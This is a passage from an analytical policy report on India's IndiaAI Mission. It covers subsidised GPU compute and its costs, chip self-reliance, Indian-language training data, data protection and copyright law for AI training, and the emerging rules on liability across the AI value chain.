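Jain and Thakur give the subsidised price as ₹65 an hour, which is an average over different kinds of GPU, according to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*. At the prices bid in 2025, a developer who needed H100s, which are suited to training large models, would have paid more, while one running a small model on an L4 would have paid much less.

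The discounts in MeitY's release also need careful reading. The winning bid for an H100 SXM was ₹170 an hour per chip, whether the customer rented one chip or a set of eight. MeitY lists the discount as 65% for the single chip and 88% for the set because its "market price" for the set works out to about ₹1,401 per chip, nearly three times its market price for one. The rent is low by either comparison, but the 88% discount is based on an oddly high market price.

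The shared computing pool passed 34,000 GPUs in May 2025 and had passed 38,000 by December, when it also had 1,050 of Google's TPUs, another kind of AI chip. The providers' data centres are in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*, and the government is adding 20,000 more GPUs. By August 2026 the number of providers had risen to fifteen (ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026)).

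The government also wants its own computers. Jain described a secure cluster of 3,000 next-generation GPUs for sovereign and strategic uses. In August 2026, a minister told Parliament that the government had ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, for a state data centre in Delhi. If that figure refers to the number format developers usually use to train language models, the system would match the peak speed of roughly 1,100 H100s. It would suit sensitive work that a ministry doesn't want on a private company's servers, but it is small compared with the commercial pool.

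### What ₹65 an hour buys

A team that books 1,000 GPUs for 30 days at the average price of ₹65 per GPU-hour uses 720,000 GPU-hours (1,000 × 24 × 30) and pays ₹4.68 crore. If ₹65 is the price after a 40% subsidy, the full rent is ₹7.8 crore and the mission pays the other ₹3.12 crore.

The same booking with H100s costs more. At the lowest bid for a one-month reservation, ₹149 an hour, the full rent would be ₹10.73 crore, of which the team would pay ₹6.44 crore. At the market price in MeitY's table, the team would pay ₹32.4 crore. Even the subsidised price is high for a university department, which may explain why the mission gives more support to the teams it selects.

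The white paper earmarks ₹4,563.36 crore for computing over five years. If the mission paid only ₹43 towards each GPU-hour, as in the first example, that money could subsidise all 38,000 GPUs running continuously for a little over three years, so the budget is roughly in proportion to the pool. The money would run out much sooner if the mission paid the full price for many large users.

By January 2026 the portal had 305 users: 114 researchers and academic institutions, 58 government bodies, 47 startups and small businesses, 36 early-stage startups, 32 students, 10 early-stage researchers and 8 IndiaAI fellows. Jain and Thakur take this as evidence that the scheme reaches newcomers as well as established institutions. The list does show that newcomers can get access, but not how much computing power each group received, since a student with one GPU and a company with thousands each count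 as one user.

The money is far more concentrated. More than 85% of over ₹1,100 crore in computing subsidies went to teams building Indian generative models, according to *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy think tank. This is hard to avoid in a programme that trains large models, but it means the scheme mainly funds a few developers and provides a smaller service for everyone else.

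In August 2026 the government reported 237 approved projects with a total of 9.318 million GPU-hours. The average project has about 39,300 hours, enough to run eight GPUs for nearly seven months. A university group could fine-tune and test models with that, but not train a large one. The total is less than 3% of the roughly 333 million hours that 38,000 GPUs could supply in a year. It probably excludes the main model builders, because Sarvam's allocation alone was larger than the reported total. MeitY's GPU count covers the chips that providers have agreed to offer, so it doesn't show how many are in use.

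### The computing behind Sarvam-105B

Sarvam's bill makes it possible to estimate what the mission bought. The forum copy of the press report says that Sarvam received 4,096 H100 SXM chips from Yotta. The lowest bid for a six-month booking of that chip was ₹139 an hour, from E2E Networks, and Yotta had to match it. For 180 days, this comes to

4,096 × 24 × 180 × ₹139 = ₹246 crore,

within 0.3% of the reported bill. Sarvam's allocation was therefore probably about 17.7 million GPU-hours, or six months on the whole cluster.

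Pretraining Sarvam-105B took only a small part of the allocated GPU time. At six operations per active parameter per token, it required about 7.4 × 10²³ operations. An H100 can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, the job would take about 515,000 GPU-hours, or just over five days on 4,096 chips. Adding Sarvam-30B brings the total to about 675,000 GPU-hours, less than 4% of the allocation. Even at 20% of peak speed, pretraining both models would use less than a tenth of the allocation.

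The formula covers only one successful pretraining run for each model. Developers also need computing for trial runs, failed runs, synthetic data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Sarvam needs it for speech models too. There is no public breakdown of how Sarvam divided its hours among these uses. The estimate shows that a team needs far more computing than its final training run uses, so a mission that budgeted only for final runs would leave its developers unable to experiment.

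American developers work on a larger scale. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train. That limit is about 135 times the estimate for Sarvam-105B, but the actual gap could be much smaller for some Claude models because Kaplan gives only an upper limit.

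At the same speed and price as before, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 69 million GPU-hours and cost about ₹965 crore. India's programme could pay for this, since the cost is roughly a fifth of the mission's computing budget and less than BharatGen's allocation.

Finding enough chips would be harder. Sarvam's cluster would need almost two years for such a run, and finishing it in three months would take about 32,000 H100s. Chips that train one model exchange results constantly, so they need very fast connections, normally within one site. The mission's 38,000 GPUs are spread over several companies and six cities, and many are weaker chips. They can serve hundreds of separate users but can't all train one model together.

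More chips alone wouldn't close the gap either. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to the growth in models' abilities in recent years. A team without those algorithms would get a weaker model from the same 10²⁶ operations. Computing power for research helps because teams discover better algorithms by running many experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

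BharatGen has promised a model with up to a trillion parameters, and the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of its cost. If the group trained a trillion-parameter model on 22 trillion tokens, as it did Param2, a dense model would need 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations and cost about ₹1,270 crore, more than BharatGen's entire allocation. A mixture of experts that used a tenth of its parameters per token would cost about ₹127 crore. BharatGen can therefore afford the model if it keeps Param2's sparse design and leaves enough money for the work besides the final training run.

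### Twelve teams or fewer

Funding twelve teams protects MeitY if any one of them fails. It also lets MeitY cover speech, video, medicine and materials, which a single developer would be unlikely to do well.

Under the training formula, increasing a model's active parameters and training text by the same factor increases the computing needed by the square of that factor. If one team received all the money instead of a twelfth of it, it would have twelve times the computing and could therefore train a model with about √12, or 3.5, times as many active parameters on 3.5 times as much text.

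MeitY hasn't split the computing power equally among the twelve developers. Palak Agarwal reported in September 2025 that BharatGen would get ₹989 crore of a ₹1,500 crore round (Agarwal (2025), in *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*). Most of the developers don't duplicate each other's work. Taking chips from a team that studies brain signals would do little to help a team building a language model, because the first team's allocation is likely to be small.

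The overlap is between Sarvam, BharatGen and Soket, which are all building large multilingual text models. Some competition between them is useful, since nobody knew in 2025 which would do best. So far, Sarvam has released a model with 105 billion parameters on less than a quarter of BharatGen's support, while BharatGen's largest release has 17 billion. This isn't proof of waste, because BharatGen's allocation has to cover more kinds of model and may run for longer, but it is a reason to check progress before paying the rest.

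MeitY could select developers in stages. Several teams would train medium-sized models, outside examiners would test them on the same tasks, and the best one or two would get enough chips for a much larger run. The call already ties payments to milestones, so the selection could take place at one of them. Elimination would suit the three text developers better than the specialists, who have no direct rivals in the programme. Teams might train their models to pass the test, so the examiners would have to keep some questions secret.

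### Slow spending and the case against subsidising chips

The mission has spent much less than the cabinet approved. The Takshashila Institution gives these figures from the government's budget papers, in crores of rupees:

| Financial year | Original budget | Revised estimate | Actually spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | – | – | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | – |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | – | – |

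If the mission spends everything planned for the first three years, it will have used about ₹1,819 crore, or 17.5% of its five-year total. To use the rest on time, it would have to spend more than ₹4,200 crore in each of the last two years.

The Takshashila Institution describes ₹1,100 crore of subsidies as disbursed, but the mission's total spending on all seven of its components was expected to be only about ₹819 crore up to March 2026. The larger sum probably includes support that the mission had approved but not yet paid. The same may be true of the team allocations.

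The mission pays for chips by the hour, at milestones, so it spends little while teams are still hiring and preparing data. Its slow start therefore doesn't prove that it is failing, but the cabinet's figure of ₹10,372 crore is a poor guide to what Indian developers have received.

*Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) objects to what the money buys. Sahdev proposes asking whether what a subsidy pays for would happen without it. The price of computing falls every year because large companies around the world compete to lower it, so a subsidy mostly gives India lower prices a few years early. Sahdev also expects the chips to be close to scrap within about eight years. Foreign competition won't produce data in India's many languages, so Sahdev would spend more of the money on it.

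The argument about ageing chips largely does not apply, because the mission mostly rents time on chips and the data centre companies bear the loss when their hardware becomes obsolete. The public could still overpay if market rents fall below the prices fixed in 2025, so MeitY should ask for new bids before the agreements end.

Sahdev is more convincing about what would happen without the subsidy, though the answer depends on the developer. Business Today has reported that Sarvam raised $234 million from investors, several times the value of its support from the mission. A company with that much money can rent its own chips. Sarvam was much less able to do so in April 2025, before it had a large model to show, and a university group may never be able to. The subsidy helps most with first attempts and public research, and a mission with limited money should withdraw it as companies become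 able to pay.

It can also be worth paying for some large training runs now, because Indian engineers learn to train large models by doing it, and waiting a few years for cheaper chips would delay that learning. That doesn't mean 44% of the budget is the right share for computing. Neither Jain and Thakur nor the mission's published plans compare that share with the gain from spending more on data.

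### Imported chips and the India Semiconductor Mission

American companies designed every chip in the pool. Having several suppliers protects Indian developers if Nvidia raises its prices or runs short of chips, but not if the US government restricts exports, since one order could cover every supplier. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models makes that risk harder to dismiss.

Jain and Thakur write that the India Semiconductor Mission, a separate programme to build a domestic chip industry, reinforces the push for computing power and will improve the long-term supply of AI hardware. Its first phase had a budget of ₹76,000 crore, more than seven times that of the IndiaAI Mission. The cabinet approved a second phase of ₹1.27 lakh crore (1.27 trillion rupees) on 15 July 2026, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026).

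Very little of this will produce AI chips soon. The Pioneer's *Finance Ministry panel clears Rs 1.25 lakh cr outlay for ISM 2.0* (2026) breaks down the twelve factories approved so far:

- One makes ordinary silicon chips.
- Two make compound semiconductors, from materials that suit power equipment and radio better than large processors.
- Nine are packaging units, which put finished chips into protective cases and connect them to the outside.

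Three of the twelve had begun commercial production by August 2026. Advanced packaging joins a GPU to its memory, but a packaging plant still depends on chips made elsewhere.

The factories also use older technology. Engineers label each generation of chipmaking in nanometres, and smaller numbers generally mean more transistors in the same space. In December 2025 Jain described India's first chips as 28 to 90 nanometres. Sachdeva puts AI chips in the 5-nanometre class, which India can't make. Several generations separate the two, and each took the leading manufacturers years of work and expensive machines from a few foreign suppliers.

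The second phase of the India Semiconductor Mission aims for India to meet 75% of its own chip demand by 2030, according to IANS's *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026). India could reach this target without making any GPUs, because cars, phones, electricity meters and household appliances use huge numbers of simpler chips. The target is therefore a poor guide to how much AI developers will depend on imported GPUs.

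Indian chip design may help sooner. The Pioneer reports that the government supports 24 design projects and that Indian teams have sent 23 finished designs to factories, some for advanced chip generations. IIT Madras and a government computing centre have designed general-purpose processors. An Indian AI chip made in Taiwan would reduce India's dependence on Nvidia's designs and prices. India would still depend on a foreign factory, and the United States has used its control over chipmaking tools to restrict what such factories make for Chinese companies.

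Sachdeva suggests that foreign partnerships and support for local design could reduce India's dependence on imported GPUs within five to ten years (by 2031–2036), though this is more a policy hope than a forecast. Sahdev estimates that GPUs bought in 2025 would be nearly worthless by about 2033. If GPU exports to India stopped now, its current chips might therefore wear out before it could replace them, and they would fall behind foreign hardware long before that.

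For the rest of this decade, India's main protection is to keep buying chips and to hold enough of them, along with spare parts, in the country to survive an interruption in supply. Research on training good models with less computing power would stretch that stock. The semiconductor programme may matter a great deal to Indian AI in the 2030s, but it can't secure the models the white paper describes.

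### A second IndiaAI Mission

In January 2026, MeitY's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced plans for a larger second mission. Athrady reported that he expected to conclude the first phase in another five to six months, which would have been by about July.

Vaishnaw outlined the second mission in February at the AI Impact Summit. It would put more emphasis on research and development, spreading the use of AI, and small businesses, according to TelecomLive's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026). He modeled it on UPI, India's shared payments system, on which banks and private companies build their own services. The comparison suggests that the second mission would provide common tools to many firms, whereas the first has mainly paid for a few developers to train models.

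The mission's successor does not seem to have a budget yet. In August the government's reply to Parliament still described the original mission's work, and in November that mission's reported size was unchanged. The government requested a review from Niti Aayog after the American order, which could change the plan. The chip programme has moved faster. It was announced in the February budget, and the cabinet approved it in July.

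A larger budget would not necessarily give developers access to more chips. The first mission is on course to spend less than a fifth of its budget in three years, so the government could increase its support severalfold without approving more money.

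## Training data, privacy law and copyright

Developers can rent more chips, but most Indian languages have too little written text to train a large model, however much a developer can pay. The IndiaAI Mission is trying to address this through AIKosh, its public repository, and MeitY also wants to let developers train on records held by hospitals, banks and public agencies. Data protection law limits the use of information about people, and copyright law limits the use of works such as books, news reports and songs. In December 2026, both were still unsettled for AI training in India because the main privacy duties had not taken effect and the leading copyright case was under appeal.

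### Why text in Indian languages is scarce

India has 22 scheduled languages, and Madva and colleagues count about 121 other major languages and more than 19,000 minor languages, dialects and creoles. The best-known training collections contain very little text in any of them. According to Pundalik and colleagues, Indian languages make up 0.01% of the training data of Meta's Llama, though nearly 18% of the world's people live in India.

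It would be hard to close the gap with books. The first phase of training for BharatGen's Param-1 used 1.52 trillion Hindi tokens. A 30,000-word Odia book is about 52,500 tokens with BharatGen's tokenizer, so matching the Hindi total would take about 29 million such books. Odia publishers can't have produced anything close to that number, so developers turn to translation and synthetic text, with the loss of local outlook that Madva and colleagues describe.

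The text that does exist is mostly formal, and in most Indian languages people speak quite differently from how they write in school or in print. Speech also varies by region. In Kannada, the word for money is *duddu* in Bengaluru but *rokka* in Dharwad. A model trained only on Kannada textbooks may write a good essay and still misunderstand a caller from Dharwad.

People write informally online, and Madva and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 900 million Indian-language internet users in 2025. But posts and chats are full of names, illnesses, debts and family quarrels, so training on everyday language tends to raise privacy problems. Books and newspapers contain less of this, but using their more formal language tends to raise copyright problems because the owners may want payment.

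### What AIKosh's numbers leave out

In February 2026, AIKosh held 10,021 datasets and 279 models from 20 sectors, according to Jain and Thakur. It also has a sandbox, a separate environment where developers can test models. Jain and Thakur single out Soket AI's EKA corpus of Indian-language text and IIT Gandhinagar's Triveni as contributions to large-scale training. They cite a government press note for the totals but no outside audit.

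The number of datasets is a poor measure of how much data a developer can train on. A table of rainfall in one district counts as one dataset, and so does a corpus of a trillion tokens. Even with an average of about 500 datasets per sector, a team working on Santali might find nothing useful. Collections can also overlap heavily. Several may include the same encyclopedia articles, for example, so combining ten collections may add much less text than their sizes suggest.

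A dataset's licence matters as much as its content. A research-only dataset would count towards the total, but a startup would need separate permission to sell a service built on it, as it does with Param2.

MeitY could publish more useful figures for each language: the number of words and hours of speech after removing duplicates, the share of the text that people originally wrote in that language, and the share that developers may use commercially. It could also report which models developers have trained on AIKosh's data. The IndiaAI Mission seems aware that usability matters, as it held a workshop on the platform in New Delhi in August, covered in India Education Diary's *IndiaAI Mission Organises Workshop on AIKosh to Strengthen India's AI-Ready Data Ecosystem* (2026). Data are usually called "AI-ready" when a developer can train on them without much further cleaning.

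### The data behind Param-1

BharatGen has described the training data for its Indian model Param-1 in some detail. About 70% of the text was English, and most or all of that came from web collections assembled by foreign organisations, such as FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Nemotron-CC. The first phase used 3.48 trillion English tokens. The Hindi text included scanned books, translations from a government-funded project called Udaan, and web text from Sangraha, a collection by the Indian research group AI4Bharat.

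Pundalik and colleagues used small classifiers to grade each document as low, medium or high quality, and kept only the high-quality ones. Simple rules removed documents that were too short, too long or badly formed. Other programs repaired broken characters and deleted exact copies. They also deleted near-copies, because websites often repeat a page with small changes.

Two of the steps used to prepare Param-1's training data had drawbacks that the developers don't discuss. In one, a program identified the language of each document and separated Hindi from English to avoid what they call "the problem of code mixing". But millions of Indians mix the two languages in a single sentence, and the white paper lists several tests of whether models can understand such sentences. The step probably removed much of the text that would have taught Param-1 to understand them.

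Another program redacted personal information, including names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. This protects private people, but a program that can't distinguish them from public figures also deletes historical information. After the first phase, Param-1 sometimes had difficulty recalling facts. Pundalik and colleagues don't link this to the redaction, and a model this small would fail to recall many facts anyway. They also give no error rate for the redaction, so nobody outside BharatGen can tell how many Hindi names it missed.

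BharatGen designed the second phase to improve the model's recall. The text was 20% material from the first corpus, 30% matched English and Hindi sentences, and 50% new material from sources such as encyclopedias, textbooks and technical manuals.

Token counts are a poor way to compare languages in the corpus because the tokenizer splits Hindi words into more pieces than English ones. Hindi makes up 30% of the first phase by tokens but between 23% and 25% by words, which may explain why BharatGen gives the share as 25%.

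### What the data protection Act requires

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 covers personal data in digital form. Jain and Thakur point out that the Act can apply when a developer builds a dataset, trains or fine-tunes a model, lets the model search documents, or keeps logs of users' questions.

A developer needs a lawful basis for each of these activities. According to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, the Act offers two: consent and a list of "certain legitimate uses" in section 7. The list covers situations such as medical emergencies, employment and state benefits. Commercial model training fits none of them well. European law allows a company to process data without consent if its legitimate interests outweigh those of the people concerned. The Indian Act has no such general ground, so a commercial developer will usually need consent for any personal data the Act covers.

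Consent is valid only for a stated purpose and for the data needed to achieve it. Suppose a clinic's app collects phone numbers and descriptions of symptoms to book appointments. The company can't later train a medical chatbot on that data unless it tells patients about the new purpose and obtains their consent. Even then, it would have to leave out the phone numbers, because a model can learn about symptoms without them.

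The developer must also take reasonable steps to keep the data secure. Failing to do so carries the Act's largest penalty, up to ₹250 crore, which is slightly more than all the support the IndiaAI Mission has reported for Sarvam. Jain and Thakur recommend treating a training dataset as a protected asset, with limits on access and a plan for breaches.

A person can withdraw consent, but this is difficult to apply to a finished model. The developer can delete the person's record from its dataset, but training has already spread the record's influence over billions of parameters. The only sure way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the record, which can cost millions of dollars, as the Indian technology think tank iSPIRT notes in *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy*. The Act doesn't specify whether a developer must retrain the model.

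### Data that people have made public

Jain and Thakur leave out the part of the Act that matters most for web text. Section 3 exempts personal data that the person concerned has made public, or that someone else has published because an Indian law required it. The International Bar Association's *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* calls this exemption unique among well-known data protection laws.

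The exemption depends on who published the information. A developer may use a woman's post about her diabetes on her own public blog without her consent, but the Act applies if her neighbour publishes the same information. King Stubb & Kasiva warn that information is not exempt just because it was scraped from a website, and advise developers to assess their datasets source by source.

That advice works for sources such as a register of company directors, which a developer can safely assume the law requires to be public. It works badly for a discussion forum, where people write about themselves and one another on the same page. Policy experts consider the test extremely hard to apply to huge mixed datasets, according to Storyboard18 (2025). No existing tool can establish whether each person named on several billion web pages agreed to be there.

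Where the exemption does apply, it removes all of the Act's protection. Someone who described their depression in a public post in 2012 can't use the Act to object when a company trains on that post in 2028. The Act also gives health information no extra protection, since it treats all categories of personal data alike. Indian developers therefore have too little freedom to use harmless news reports about other people, and perhaps too much freedom to use intimate posts that their writers have forgotten.

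Universities may also be able to rely on the Act's exemption for processing data for research, archiving or statistics. It applies if nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person and the work meets government standards. The exemption could cover much of BharatGen's work at IIT Bombay. It is less clear whether it would still apply if a company later sold a product built on the resulting model.

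Most of these duties are not yet in force. The government notified the rules under the Act in November 2025, more than two years after Parliament passed it. The provisions for a Data Protection Board took effect immediately. Registration of consent managers, companies that help people manage their permissions, was scheduled to follow a year later. The main duties on consent, purpose, security and erasure apply only after 18 months, in May 2027. Jain and Thakur describe the duties in the present tense and don't mention these dates.

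Storing personal data also counts as processing under the Act, so a developer who finishes training in early 2027 but keeps the dataset for its next model will still need a lawful basis for storing it from May.

### Taking the model to the data

Much of India's most useful data has never been public. Hospitals have patient records, and banks have years of transactions and recorded calls in many languages. On 30 October 2026 S. Krishnan of MeitY released a handbook on how developers could train on such data without receiving a copy of it. Its framework is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI Training, which MeitY prepared with iSPIRT. The handbook is a draft for discussion and creates no legal duties.

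Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) lists four barriers to data sharing that the handbook identifies: privacy risks, risks to the sharing institution, the lack of a trusted framework, and costs that often exceed the benefits. The handbook also rejects the simplest remedy, removing names and ID numbers, because the remaining details can often still identify a person. For example, a file that mentions a 34-year-old woman surgeon in a small town can identify her without giving her name.

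The framework has four technical parts, which would work together roughly as follows:

1. A hospital offers a dataset through a data exchange platform, where a developer finds it.
2. The two agree an electronic contract that software can read. It sets out what the developer may use, for which purpose and on what conditions.
3. The developer's model goes into a secure data environment. iSPIRT calls this a confidential clean room, which it describes in *DEPA-Training* as an isolated place for computing. The model trains there, and the developer never sees the raw records.
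4. The training uses differential privacy, which limits what the finished model can reveal about any one person.

Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, summed up the idea as "the model travels to the data", according to Webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026).

The fourth part is necessary because a model can memorise its training text. Even if a developer never opens a patient's file, the model might later repeat a line from it. Differential privacy has an exact definition. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one includes a certain patient and the other doesn't. A training method *M* is private if, for every set of possible results *R*,

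P(M(D) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ R) + δ.

Here ε measures how much one patient's record can change the chance of a given answer, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Suppose a model trained without a patient's record has a 1% chance of giving an answer that seems to reveal her illness. Ignoring δ, adding her record can raise that chance to at most 1.1% if ε is 0.1, and to 2.7% if ε is 1. If ε is 5, the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't protect her in this case.

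Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far any one record can change the parameters at each step, then adding random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate and hides rare patterns more than common ones. A model trained this way may learn a lot about diabetes but almost nothing about a disease that affects forty patients. Privacy loss also accumulates across training runs. Two runs on the same records with ε = 1 can together reach ε = 2, so a hospital has to track how much of its "privacy budget" developers have used.

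### Who benefits from the framework

A contract between a bank and a developer doesn't give the bank's customers a say, as critics of the handbook have pointed out. iSPIRT replies that relying on consent alone can also do harm. It cites a Canadian stroke registry that in 2004 had to ask each patient for permission. Among patients who agreed, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not give consent. A model trained only on the patients who agreed would have greatly underestimated how deadly strokes are.

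This is strong evidence that requiring consent can distort medical data, but it supports an exception for medical research more than it supports letting lenders train on customers' accounts without asking them. iSPIRT accepts that consent must remain where the law requires it. The framework is meant for de-identified data, but the data protection Act still applies if someone can identify the people in it, which is often possible, according to the handbook. A clean room makes misuse harder but doesn't provide a lawful basis for processing personal data.

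Other critics say the handbook offers little new, since Finland and Britain already run secure environments for health data. iSPIRT replies that the common contracts and technical standards are new. It cites a brain tumour study led by Penn Medicine in the United States, in which 71 institutions spent years negotiating separate agreements. A standard contract that cut this to a few months would be worth having even if every component were old. However, iSPIRT helped write the handbook, so its claims need testing in practice.

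The first tests are likely to be in finance and health care, where pilots are planned, according to *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026). The handbook describes a potential $500 billion in AI-driven value for the Indian economy by 2030. There are no pilot results yet, so that figure shows the sponsors' ambition rather than what the framework will achieve. MeitY is also considering a pilot at IIT Hyderabad for data trusts, which would manage access to data for a particular sector (IANS, *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad*, 2026).

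Neither plan would help much with pretraining. A general language model needs trillions of words from many sources, including text that hospital records rarely contain, such as stories in Santali. The framework is better suited to the small, specialised models in the white paper's plan, such as one fine-tuned on scans from twenty hospitals. Recorded calls to banks could also help train speech models on natural conversation, if the banks had a lawful basis for offering them.

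### One licence for copyrighted works

Developers of general models will still depend mainly on published text, so the price of using it matters a great deal. India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which handles copyright, set up a committee on the question. Part I of its working paper proposes a "hybrid model".

The committee first considered several simpler options. The law could exempt training from copyright, permit text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) with or without an opt-out for owners, or leave developers and owners to negotiate. It could also let a society that represents many owners license a whole class of works, including those of non-members. According to Jain and Thakur, the committee found none of these suitable. It argued that free use would weaken the incentive to create and, over time, leave the country with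 less human writing, music and art.

Under the hybrid model, a developer would have a blanket licence to train on every work it had accessed lawfully, without negotiating with anyone. It would owe royalties only once it commercialised the resulting product. A government-appointed committee would set the rates, which courts could review. A central body would collect the royalties and distribute them to copyright owners.

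Lekhani, an invented company in Pune, buys books and newspaper subscriptions and trains a model on them in 2028. It owes nothing that year, when it has no revenue, or in 2029, when it gives the model away to universities. In the last ten months of 2030, it earns ₹4 crore a month from subscriptions, a total of ₹40 crore. At an invented rate of 2% of revenue, it would owe ₹0.8 crore (8 million rupees). If the central body kept a tenth for its costs and divided the rest equally among 200,000 works, owners would receive ₹36 per work.

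A developer with a hundred times the revenue would raise that to ₹3,600. The scheme's value to writers would therefore depend almost entirely on whether it reached the largest companies, most of which are foreign.

Jain and Thakur's account leaves open whether the royalty is a share of revenue or of profit. If Lekhani lost money in 2030, it would owe 8 million rupees in the first case and nothing in the second. The account also leaves open which company would have commercialised the work if Lekhani published its model for free and another company built a profitable service on it. That gap matters in India because Sarvam and others publish models so that businesses can build on them.

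### What owners and developers would gain and lose

A small publisher gains the most from central collection. A Marathi poet can't negotiate with OpenAI, and a payment of ₹36 is more than the poet would otherwise receive. A large news agency may lose, because under a blanket licence it could no longer refuse to sell access to its archive or set its own price. A government committee would set the price instead.

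How the body divides royalties could also affect the supply of Indian-language text. If it paid by word count, most royalties would go to English and Hindi publishers, who need the incentive least. Higher rates for languages with little text would serve the white paper's aims better, though they would be harder to justify to English-language publishers.

The scheme would appeal to new developers mainly because it offers certainty: they could train on any lawfully obtained book without fear of a lawsuit, and pay only after they had customers. The objection is that Indian companies would pay royalties that competitors elsewhere avoid. A developer in Singapore can copy lawfully accessed works for computational analysis without permission or payment. If a foreign company could train there and sell its model in India without owing royalties, developers that train in India would be at a disadvantage.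 Charging every company that sells to Indian users would remove most of that disadvantage, but would be harder to enforce.

Jain and Thakur place the Indian proposal between Singapore's broad exception and China's requirement that developers take their training data from legitimate sources. The proposal clearly differs from Singapore's exception on payment, but the contrast with China is weaker because DPIIT's licence would also cover only lawfully accessed works. They support their account of China with a 2024 ruling in which the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service liable for producing images too similar to the character Ultraman. That ruling concerned a model's output, so it doesn't show that China restricts training more than India would.

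### The case against OpenAI

An Indian court has taken a view closer to Singapore's. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI for using its reports to train ChatGPT, the first such suit by an Indian media house. Srivastava's *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news* reports that on 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to restrain OpenAI while the case continues, and found that storing ANI's material for training did not infringe copyright. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, describe the ruling as the first Indian decision on whether training a large language model infringes copyright.

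Kishor (2026) reports in *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT* that Justice Amit Bansal treated the training as "fair dealing". That conflicts with MeitY's governance guidelines of November 2025, in which the ministry interprets the Copyright Act's exception for private use and research as limited to non-commercial work and as excluding research by organisations. If the judge is right, OpenAI can train for free on copyrighted content that DPIIT would make it pay to use.

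The court also found that an injunction would harm millions of ChatGPT users and the development of language models in India, and that such models would become economically unviable if developers needed licences from many sources. DPIIT's committee proposed a single licence to avoid that problem, although Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, presents the court's view as a disagreement with DPIIT. The court's point is a good argument against separate negotiations but a much weaker one against a single royalty at a low rate.

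The order is interim. At this stage a court asks whether the claimant has a good enough case at first sight and which side would suffer more from waiting. ANI has appealed, arguing that Indian law provides for "fair dealing" and not "fair use", according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). Fair use, the American rule, lets a court weigh several factors for any kind of use, while fair dealing in India covers only the purposes listed in the statute, such as private study, criticism and news reporting. Commercial training does not obviously fit any of them, so the appeal has a serious chance. In mid-September the court asked OpenAI to reply.

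Parliament could introduce the royalty DPIIT proposes even if ANI loses and the courts decide that the present Act lets AI companies train on copyrighted work without paying. The companies would then resist paying for what they could already do for free. If ANI wins, they may come to prefer DPIIT's blanket licence to facing thousands of separate claims.

Indian developers who train models in the meantime can reduce their risk by keeping a record of their sources. DPIIT's licence would protect only developers who could show that they had obtained each work lawfully. A record would also help with privacy, which a copyright ruling doesn't settle. Even if a developer may freely copy a newspaper report, the report may name a patient or a crime victim who didn't choose to be in it, and from May 2027 the developer will need a lawful basis for using that person's data.

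## Who is accountable for a model's effects

Privacy and copyright law mostly govern what goes into a model. India has much less law on who must answer when a finished model harms someone. Jain and Thakur argue that the company offering the final service can't be the only one responsible, because the developer of the underlying model made choices that affect every service built on it. They want duties divided among the developer that trains a model, the deployer that offers it to the public and the platform that carries the service, which policymakers together call the value chain.

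The idea comes from the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which MeitY published in November 2025. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras wrote them after an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. The committee wanted India to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It thought existing laws could deal with many of the risks and saw no need at that stage for a separate AI law.

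### What the Guidelines ask of developers

The committee favours "graded" liability. A company's responsibility would depend on its role in the AI supply chain, how much risk it could anticipate and how much care it took. A developer that tested its model for dangerous medical advice and warned its customers about the results would bear less blame than one that did no testing.

The Guidelines don't explain how to weigh these factors against one another. If a careless developer never dealt with the person harmed but a careful deployer did, a court would find little help in the text for dividing the blame between them.

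The practical part of the document asks anyone who develops or deploys AI in India to:

- obey existing laws;
- show regulators, when asked, that they do;
- adopt voluntary codes and standards on matters such as privacy and fairness;
- give people a way to report harm, and resolve complaints within a reasonable time;
- publish reports on the risks to people in India, or give them to regulators in confidence if they contain sensitive information;
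- explore technical safeguards, such as automated checks for bias.

The reports can include the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Jain and Thakur also write that the Guidelines support compliance through "documentation", but this list does not include writing technical documentation or passing it to the companies that build on a developer's model.

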